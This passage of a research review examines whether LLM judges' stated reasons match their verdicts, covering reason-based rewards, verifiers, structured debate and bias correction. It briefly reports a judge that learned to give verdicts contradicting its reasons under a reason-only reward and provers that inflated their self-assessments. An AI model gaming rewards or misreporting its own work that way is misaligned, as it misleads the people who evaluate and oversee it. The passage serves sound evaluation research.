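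Some of the improvement under the joint reward was to be expected, because the reward and the test used the same kind of lists. Creative writing is a fairer test because a different group of people supplied the reasons. On that test, the joint reward prevented the decline but raised the score only 0.014 above its starting point. One-sided praise may also have nearly disappeared partly because GPT-5 was told to keep only problems and errors in the lists, so a reason that only praises an answer would seldom match anything.

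Rewarding the model only for its reasons didn't work. Its verdicts no longer affected the reward, and it learned to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

The joint reward also made verdicts more accurate on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle differences and resist stylistic ones, and on JudgeBench.

| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict-only | RM-Bench, joint | JudgeBench, verdict-only | JudgeBench, joint |
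|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

The best judges in Norman and colleagues' tests did much better on JudgeBench, so these figures are mainly useful for comparing the two rewards.

The Qwen team then used each 30-billion-parameter judge to train a chatbot and tested both chatbots on Arena-Hard v2. The chatbot trained with the joint-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the other chatbot. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Arena-Hard relies on LLM judges, so these gains don't show that people would prefer the first chatbot's answers.

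### Is 0.4 a low score?

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, a rationale isn't faithful just because it matches people's reasons. Here the training prompt tells the judge to predict which answer experts will favour. A judge trained this way may learn what reasons experts tend to write without basing its verdict on them.

The score also gives no credit for valid reasons that the experts left out. In another of the Qwen team's examples, a user wants a list of moves for a character in a fighting game. The judge trained only on verdicts pointed out that answer B misspells the character's name, Valencia, as "Valcia". This is true and specific, but it got no credit because it isn't on the experts' list. The judge also noted that answer A includes all the required sections. The matching model gave no credit for this either, although the experts had written that B lacks one of those sections, "Unique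 Abilities". The judge scored 0 of 3. It had missed a serious error, since B gets the name of the game wrong, but its reasons had some merit.

At other times the matching is lenient. When a programmer asked how to stop a conversion tool from adding certain imports to a file, the experts faulted answer A for lacking an option aimed at those imports. The jointly trained judge wrote that A doesn't mention that the user might have to adjust imports by hand. The matching model counted these as the same point.

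To test the matching, the Qwen team repeated it with DeepSeek-R1 and got almost the same average scores (R² = 0.98), but this doesn't show whether either model agrees with people. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared a model grader with people on a related task, deciding whether a rationale is properly grounded. The model and the human majority disagreed on 42 rationales, 33 of which the model rejected and the majority accepted. If the matching model is similarly strict, judges recover more of the experts' reasons than their scores suggest.

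The biggest gap is that the Qwen team doesn't report a human score for comparison, meaning how many of one expert's reasons another expert would recover. Each HelpSteer3 list also combines several people's comments, so even someone who contributed to it might not score 1.

One published example allows a rough check of the human average. A user claims that a British minister admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher, and the combined list contains three faults in one of the answers. In the published comments, which seem to be abridged, one evaluator raises two of the faults, another raises one, and the third raises at most one. Their average score would be at most 4/9, or 0.44, even though all three helped produce the list. A single example can't establish the human average, but on this evidence a score of 0.4 may not be far below it.

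Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. The models ranked in a similar order on HelpSteer3 and on the creative-writing set, with a rank correlation of 0.85. However, the creative-writing set excludes every example on which its annotators disagreed, which reduced it from 350 examples to 207.

### R-Align and the training of chatbots

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, to train copies of the same chatbot. The judges were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.1% and 74.7%. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse even though its judge kept giving it higher rewards.

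Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' reasons. They define spurious correctness as the share of right verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference rationale. In their example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One reply offers comfort and practical advice, and the other lectures the user about public-speaking anxiety. The judge rightly prefers the first, but only because it has bullet points.

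Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales. For HelpSteer3, it combined the human comments. The other two datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, record only which answer is better, so Gemini received that verdict and wrote a justification for it. To grade a judge, Gemini identifies the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the judge's rationale names them. The grade is yes or no, whereas MetaJudge counts each reason.

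Lai and colleagues then trained judges with a reward of 1 if both the verdict and the reasons were right, and 0 otherwise. They used a cheaper grader, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, for this training. The table gives results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Right verdicts | Share of those with unmatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict-only reward | 75.5% | 46.9% |
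| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

Verdict-only training again made the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons worse. The effect was much weaker for an 8-billion-parameter judge, whose spurious correctness fell by about one point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one to two points on the other two datasets. R-Align lowered spurious correctness for both judges on all three datasets.

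Chatbots trained with R-Align judges also did somewhat better. The original chatbot averaged 53.9 over eight tests. Training it with a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the average to 59.1 with the untrained version of the judge, 59.4 with the verdict-only version and 61.7 with the R-Align version. But with the smaller R-Align judge, the chatbot's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

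Lai and colleagues also report that the share of pairs on which a judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right predicts the quality of the resulting chatbot much better than the judge's accuracy does. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the chatbots' average scores, depending on the dataset, while that share had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. But the calculation appears to cover only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, strongly affects the result. The next table includes correlations recalculated from the published scores without RRM-32B.

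| Dataset | Accuracy, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Verdict and reasons, all judges | Verdict and reasons, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The stricter measure still does better, but by a much smaller margin. RRM-32B still stands out because its accuracy did not predict that it would spoil the chatbot's training.

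### When several rationales are valid

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that more than one valid argument can lead to the same verdict, so strict matching may penalise good reasons. They argue that this matters little in practice because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail the test, which suggests that the decisive reasons in good preference data are fairly objective.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, graded the matches and got the best score. GPT-5 and Claude come from other companies and also did well, but models from different companies can share habits that people don't have. The references are most doubtful for PPE-Preference. When Gemini judged those pairs itself, it agreed with the human verdict only 62.7% of the time, so for over a third of them it had to justify a verdict it would not have reached.

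People checked Gemini's grading of 53 rationales by Qwen3-14B, and its decisions matched theirs with an F1 of 0.90. This supports Gemini's comparison of rationales with the reference, but it doesn't show that a rationale that differs from the reference is wrong.

Results depend heavily on the measure. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5's reasons passed R-Align's test for 88% of its right verdicts, while no model in the Qwen study recovered much more than 40% of the expert reasons. A judge can pass R-Align's test by naming the decisive factor, but to score high in the Qwen study it must name nearly every fault the experts listed. R-Align also leaves out wrong verdicts. For these reasons, neither figure is a general estimate of how often judges are right for the wrong reasons.

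Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to using reference rationales at all, partly because a reason can resemble the reference and still rest on an unsupported claim. Their method, DeCert, instead checks whether a rationale's claims are supported, whether it covers the important issues and whether its assessments lead to the verdict. Qwen3-8B scored 76.2% on RM-Bench when trained on these scores and verdicts, and 73.5% when trained on verdicts alone. But DeCert still measures coverage against a list, which another model draws up from the question and the two answers, so a rationale earns no coverage credit for raising a point that this model overlooked.

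*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a simpler check. A grader model reads the question, both answers and the judge's rationale for a correct verdict, then decides whether the rationale identifies a specific, substantive difference between the answers. The difference can be a strength or a fault, so a judge can get credit for a valid point that no expert mentioned. But the grader's instructions treat conciseness as a surface property, even though it matters to a user who asked for a short answer.

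### Legal experts and extracted reasons

A rationale can also fail in the opposite way, by reflecting what a model relied on without giving a reason an expert would accept. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) found this with a small language model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The model doesn't write reasons, so the researchers used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages of each case that most affected its prediction.

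Like Fayyaz and colleagues, they tested faithfulness by hiding text. The model's confidence should stay high when it is given only the extracted passages and fall when those passages are removed. On scales adjusted for the model's response to a blank text, MaRC scored 0.61 on the first test and 0.78 on the second, ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, and randomly chosen passages scored 0.25 and 0.45.

One legal expert then selected passages from ten cases by hand, and a second judged whether each of the three sources' passages supported a finding of violation and whether they were sufficient to reach one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an". The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long parts of them, which preserved the order of events. These were much more often sufficient, although they contained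 fewer words in total than MaRC's.

MaRC's results show that passages can score well on faithfulness tests and still be useless to a lawyer. However, ten cases and one assessor are too few to estimate rates precisely, and broken fragments are a different problem from fluent but mistaken reasons.

Namazov and colleagues also tested whether LLM judges could replace the second expert. Without examples, agreement on whether the passages were sufficient, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.22 for Mixtral and −0.03 for Gemma 2. On whether the passages supported the finding, it was 0.29, 0.03 and −0.23, respectively. Showing the judges four of the expert's assessments as examples raised Gemma's agreement but lowered Llama's. The margins of error are wide because there were only 30 sets of passages. All three models date from 2024 or earlier.

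A later study of cases from the same court, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), had three people and three model judges score written legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, the models' scores agreed with each other far more than the people's did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. Yet each model's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. The people ranked the three set-ups that produced the reasoning in the same order, so their low alpha reflects different uses of the five-point scale more than different views of which reasoning was best.

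## Ways to make a judge's reasons checkable

Lists of expert reasons are expensive to collect, and a judge that learns to write such reasons may still reach its verdicts in some other way. Other remedies make the reasons easier to check, whether by a program, a second model, the other agents in a debate or a person. A developer can also ignore the rationale and correct the judge's average error.

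### What a program can check

A program can check any reason that has an exact answer, such as a word count or a claim that code crashes. If a judge quotes the answer it is grading, the program can search that answer for the quoted words. This check would suit the notes in the locked-evidence method.

A match proves only that the quoted words appear in the source. The fact-checking assistant that Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built for *Human-AI Complementarity* guaranteed that its indented quotations came from the cited web page, but it came with a warning that the quoted evidence might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. In the seasons example, a judge could quote "In summer the Earth moves closer to the Sun" exactly and still wrongly praise it as the right cause. Of the four questions about a rationale, the main one a program can check is whether a stated reason is true.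 If the task has a strict rule, such as a word limit, a program can also confirm that the reason supports the verdict, but it can't determine whether the reason produced the verdict.

Some researchers have tried to use a program's results in training, so that the explanation agrees with them from the start. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained mostly small models to write an explanation followed by a formal claim, such as how the running time of some code grows with its input. A program or other external check supplied the correct claim. During training, a simple classifier had to predict the correct claim from the average of the model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally for each word) over the explanation.

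For code, the classifier learned to recover 12 properties, including the type of algorithm and the running time, with an average score of 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without this training, but the written explanations were still useless. Given a selection sort, which orders a list by repeatedly moving the smallest remaining item into place, one model correctly labelled the running time as O(n²) but wrote the explanation "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the running time there as O(n). Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed examples from a follow-up run and found that about 18% of the explanations gave the right running time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

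The models had learned to write from explanations deliberately paired with the wrong code, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary judge makes such mistakes. The more general finding is that giving the classifier up to 10,000 times more weight didn't improve the text. Training the classifier adjusts the hidden states but never rewards the words the model writes.

A second experiment used Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The researchers paired valid proofs with explanations of why they fail, and invalid proofs with explanations of why they work. A classifier trained on the explanations gave a verdict that matched the explanation every time. So a high score for such a classifier doesn't mean that the explanation is true. A program has to check the sentences the reader will see, because correct labels or hidden states can accompany a false paragraph.

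### Asking a second model narrower questions

Most reasons are too loosely worded for a program to check, so developers ask another model to check them. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined explanations of why a system had denied a request. In the cases it used, an exact check could determine whether an explanation's advice worked, meaning that changing the facts it named would reverse the decision. Three model judges rated the explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. The chance that they rated an explanation with working advice above one without it was only 56% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. When asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request approved, one judge, Luna, reached 97%. But developers would need the exact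 check to know that Luna could answer this question reliably.

Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, argue for using narrow questions to check research agents, which search the web over many steps to answer a question. A checker that has to decide whether the final answer is right must repeat most of the research and often makes similar mistakes. Their system, DeepVerifier, instead summarises the agent's steps and compares them with 13 common types of failure. It then writes follow-up questions about suspicious points, such as "Does source X state claim Y?" A second agent looks up the answers, and a third uses them to score the original answer.

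The published percentages fit a test of 90 answers, 42 of them wrong, which gives the following counts.

| Checker | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge that looks nothing up | 6 of 42 | 0 of 48 | 60% |
| Agent that checks the whole answer | 20 of 42 | 3 of 48 | 72% |
| DeepVerifier | 30 of 42 | 10 of 48 | 76% |

Asking narrow questions caught ten more errors than having an agent check the whole answer, but it also rejected seven more right answers, a net gain of three. This is a good trade if a missed error is much worse than a false alarm. DeepVerifier also generates questions only about points that look suspicious, so it misses errors that look normal in the summary.

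FActScore's pipeline, which splits a text into claims and checks each one, could also be applied to a rationale, but splitting can introduce errors. A claim may lose a qualifier or contain a "he" that no longer refers to anyone. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to avoid this. It finds the part of a sentence that evidence could confirm or refute, replaces pronouns with names, and notes relationships such as cause or negation before splitting the sentence. Across six tests, the pipeline using this model reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts) of 71.75%, compared with 69.76% for VeriScore, an earlier splitting prompt, and 65.51% for FActScore's prompt. If supported and unsupported texts were equally common, a score of 71.75% would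 mean that more than a quarter of them were labeled incorrectly.

Splitting too finely makes this worse. In four of the six tests, a text counted as supported only if every claim in it was. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of true claims, and its errors are independent. A true sentence will pass 86% of the time if it is split into three claims (0.95³), but only 57% if it is split into eleven (0.95¹¹). FActScore's prompt produced about eleven claims per sentence, and VeriScore's produced fewer than three.

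These tests used biographies and chatbot replies, not judges' rationales. A rationale should be easier to check in one respect, because many of its claims are about answers the checker already has. In the ChatEval debate about stress, Alice wrote that Assistant 2 had added social support. Asking "Does Assistant 1 advise spending time with other people?" would have exposed the mistake. But questions about what the answers contain can't settle whether detail matters more than brevity.

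Even if every claim is true, the claims may not support the verdict. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, test for this by removing one at a time. Their model decides whether a document supports a claim by asking itself questions and answering them from the document. During training, a second model tries to reach the verdict from those answers alone, then tries again without each answer in turn:

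- If the verdict was right and removing the answer makes it wrong, the question was necessary and scores 1.
- If the verdict stays right, the question was redundant and scores 0.5.
- If the verdict stays wrong, the question scores 0.
- If removing the answer corrects a wrong verdict, the question was harmful and scores −1.

The set's score is the lowest score of any question in it, so useful questions can't offset a harmful one. Asking the second model directly to rate each question's relevance had failed because it rated nearly all of them at about 0.9. The trained model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and refuted claims, was 86.3% on familiar kinds of data and 69.8% on new kinds.

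A developer could test a judge's reasons the same way, by deleting one at a time and checking whether a second model still reaches the verdict. But if either of two reasons is enough on its own, both will look redundant. The test also doesn't establish that the reasons are faithful, because the second model draws the conclusion instead of the judge.

A plausible explanation can also mislead the model that checks it. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with them. Deliberately persuasive explanations misled the judges no more than plain ones did. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, but only 10% of the time with a text that gave no support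 for the answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the opposite error on compliance tasks where the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. Elaborate accounts of the procedure made some model overseers reject correct work, but didn't make overseers miss errors. In both cases, the writing changed how willing the models were to accept an answer. Giving the checker a single claim and its source, without the rest of the rationale, would probably reduce this influence.

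Mathematics has the most developed system of this kind. The meta-verifier that Shao and colleagues trained checks whether the flaws reported in a proof exist and justify its score, so it answers the questions of truth and support. They later used it to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses it several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
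3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw holds up, it gets full marks.
4. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

Shao and colleagues also found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of its reward:

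reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score × meta-verifier's rating)

A model that submits a worthless proof and admits that the proof is worthless can receive a reward of 0.24, while one that claims full marks for the same proof gets nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so admitting failure is never rewarded more than succeeding.

### A fixed format for debate

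Agents in a debate can check one another's reasons, but they can agree on an answer without agreeing on why. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how the drug works. If the panel reported only its vote, readers wouldn't see this disagreement.

Wang and Yang tested this on 500 four-option questions from MedQA and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, which have three to ten options and come with an expert's reasoning steps. Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered each question. In one condition, they voted independently. In the debate condition, each copy read the other two responses and answered again before the vote.

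The researchers compared only agents that had chosen the majority answer. A program split each agent's reasoning into steps and matched every step to the closest one in another agent's reasoning. One small model flagged contradictions between matched steps, and another scored how similar the matched steps were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The table includes a third condition, a structured debate.

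| Set-up | MedQA: contradictions | MedQA: similarity | MedQA: no majority | MedThink: contradictions | MedThink: similarity | MedThink: no majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 10.8% | 0.801 | 0% | 16.1% | 0.801 | 5.8% |
| Free debate, before | 10.4% | 0.801 | 0.4% | 14.4% | 0.801 | 5.6% |
| Free debate, after | 3.5% | 0.787 | 15.2% | 5.4% | 0.769 | 14.2% |
| Structured debate, before | 11.7% | 0.835 | 0.6% | 13.7% | 0.836 | 5.2% |
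| Structured debate, after | 9.8% | 0.912 | 0.4% | 12.7% | 0.914 | 0.4% |

After a free debate, the agents contradicted each other much less, but their reasoning also had less in common. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They suggest that agents pressed to revise their reasoning delete disputed steps without adopting shared ones, and that some copy an answer without its reasons. On MedThink-Bench, the debating agents covered 80.2% of the experts' steps, compared with 88.8% for independent voters.

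Part of the drop in contradictions comes from selection. About 15% of questions had no majority answer after the free debate and so left the sample, and these were probably the harder ones. If every matched step on those questions were a contradiction, the rate would be higher than for independent votes. That assumption is extreme, but the size of the drop is still uncertain. The loss of similarity is small. On a measure that combines similarity and contradictions, free debate made no clear difference on MedQA compared with independent votes. It lowered the score on MedThink-Bench by 0.3 standard deviations with Qwen, and by 1.3 in a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B.

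The prompts may explain some of the result. The first-round prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step and give an answer. In the free debate, the second-round prompt includes only the instruction to answer, although the general instructions still mention step-by-step reasoning. Agents that wrote less in the second round would contradict each other less and cover fewer expert steps, even if their views hadn't changed.

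The structured debate requires each step to have a claim and a ground, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the second round, agents must also agree with, disagree with or extend specific claims by the others, and they must give a ground for any disagreement. Agents may change their answer only if they find an error in their own reasoning or see a more convincing ground. The format makes the output about 9% longer and requires no extra model calls.

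In one example, a patient has a fasting blood sugar of 140 mg/dL on two occasions. In the free debate, agent A prefers the drug metformin and agrees with "Agent B's reasoning", while B cites "the analysis Agent A provided". Neither offers medical evidence. In the structured version, A claims that the readings meet the criteria for type 2 diabetes and gives as its ground the diagnostic threshold of 126 mg/dL on two occasions, which a reader can look up. A also disagrees with B over insulin, although B says in the same round that it is reaffirming metformin. A reader with the earlier transcript could check whether B had ever proposed insulin.

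The structured format raised similarity from 0.84 to 0.91 and left most contradictions visible, which is more useful to someone auditing a panel than smooth text that hides them. In one case about a patient in shock from blood loss, two agents first stated that resistance in the blood vessels falls, then corrected themselves to say that it rises. Among the 50 correctly answered questions with the least similar reasoning in each set-up, contradictory premises appeared in 12 on MedQA and 15 on MedThink-Bench with the structured format, compared with two and one in the free debate.

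It is less clear that the agents' reasoning converged. An agent that must respond to a named claim will often repeat the claim's wording, which raises similarity even when its position hasn't changed. Removing the format's labels from the text reduced the effect by only 6% to 10%, but this left the repeated content in place. Three people with medical training rated 50 pairs of responses, and their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the combined measure, though most of the pairs were already similar. The structured debate covered 85.6% of the expert steps, more than the free debate but less than the independent vote.

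With Qwen, the structured debate was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the independent vote on both datasets, and with Llama it was 6 points less accurate, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Wang and Yang recommend the format for auditing and don't claim that it improves accuracy.

The format therefore lets readers ask whether a reason is true, but someone still has to look up the grounds to find out. The study also used exam questions, not verdicts on other models' answers. In a debate between judges, the grounds could be quotations from the answers being judged. Under this format, when Alice claimed that only Assistant 2 mentioned social support, Bob would have had to agree or disagree, and he could have disagreed by quoting Assistant 1's advice to join a support group.

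### Whether rationales help people

A rationale's value to a human reviewer depends on whether it helps them catch wrong verdicts. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which collected 3,000 human ratings, found that model-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it, even when the question was one of common sense.

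Jain and colleagues ran the most informative test, because they showed different groups of raters different parts of a fact-checking model's output: search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts or a confidence score. The paid raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The analysis focuses on 280 sentences on which the fact-checking model had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

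When the model was right, raters who saw only the search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, the two groups were about equally accurate (64.0% and 61.5%). Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Reasoning without a verdict did not significantly reduce accuracy. The harm therefore seems to come from seeing a conclusion together with an argument or a confidence score.

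In a later round, raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy was higher. Quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and the full output with confidence scores lowered it. A developer who tested a review screen only on beginners would have missed these changes.

Explanations did help in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw a model's answers with explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and avoided 47.5% of its mistakes. Those who saw only the answers agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones and avoided 27.5% of the mistakes. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with explanations and 48.5% without. These figures imply that the model was right on about 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did better than the model alone.

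The difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an argument against the text, while checking a fact about the world requires outside evidence. A judge's rationale can call for either kind of check. A reviewer can check "Answer A has three sentences" immediately, but needs a source to check "Answer A gives the wrong cause".

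Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't help people make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions without making their decisions more accurate, and fewer people outperformed the model when its explanations were persuasive. People do show some skepticism, though. Participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) who talked with a model were no more accurate than the model alone, but they moved less towards its guess when it was wrong.

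People can decide what matters first, so that a model's proposals don't anchor their judgment. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that reviewers who correct a model's proposed decisions are drawn towards those decisions. In its workflow, people remain responsible for the judgment, and the model only finds statements with the same meaning across many responses. This settles in advance which reasons a competent person would give, but it takes more human work.

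People can also check a judge's general behaviour instead of its individual verdicts. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarises a judge's decisions on harmful content as a short set of rules, which can be tested against each decision. The rules predicted the judge's verdicts well. In a user study, people found the rules much more useful than a simpler summary, but understood the judge only marginally better with them.

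### Correcting the judge's average error

A developer who only wants to know how often a chatbot answers correctly can use a biased judge and ignore its rationales. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small set of human labels to measure and remove the bias.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction based on two error rates. Let θ be the true share of correct answers. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that it fails. The judge's expected pass rate is then

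p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones. If a chatbot is right half the time, the judge will pass 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of its answers. The formula recovers the true figure, since (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time would get a pass rate of 66%, so the uncorrected scores also understate the difference between the two chatbots, showing six percentage points instead of ten.

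Prediction-powered inference, the other main method, is simpler. People label a random sample that the judge has also labelled, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error from its overall pass rate. If the judge passes 60% of the sample and people pass 50%, the developer subtracts ten points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the method's variance, which lets us compare the two corrections with using human labels alone. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, calculated for a chatbot that is right half the time, with 200 human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

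| Method | Judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones | Judge is right on 95% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Correction by error rates | ±8.9 points | ±3.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.0 points | ±3.1 points |

The weaker judge adds almost nothing to the human labels, and the first correction makes its estimate less precise than one from human labels alone. The better judge halves the margin. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must classify more than about 85% of each correctly before the first correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

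Prediction-powered inference has a different weakness because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the human-labelled sample as on the new answers. If 75% of the answers in the sample are correct, the weaker judge's two kinds of error cancel out, since it passes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75% of them. The developer would find no bias and report 60% for the chatbot that is right half the time. The correction by error rates still gives 50%, because it uses separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers.

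Both methods fail if the judge's error rates are different for a new chatbot, for example because the chatbot is from the same model family as the judge or writes in a style the judge overrates. A developer comparing several chatbots therefore needs human labels for each one. Both methods also treat those labels as correct, so they adjust the judge's average to match people's average, including any mistakes people share.

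The corrections work when used carefully. On Chatbot Arena, the 95% confidence intervals that Lee and colleagues calculated for six chatbots' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated chatbots with no real difference between them. Standard tests on uncorrected judge scores reported false differences, while corrected tests kept such errors near the intended rate. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels, because the correction can do worse than ordinary methods when there are very few labels.

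These corrections adjust averages but don't change individual verdicts. When the weaker judge in the example passes an answer, the chance that the answer is correct is 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%. One in four of its passes is therefore wrong, and the corrected average can't be used to identify which ones.
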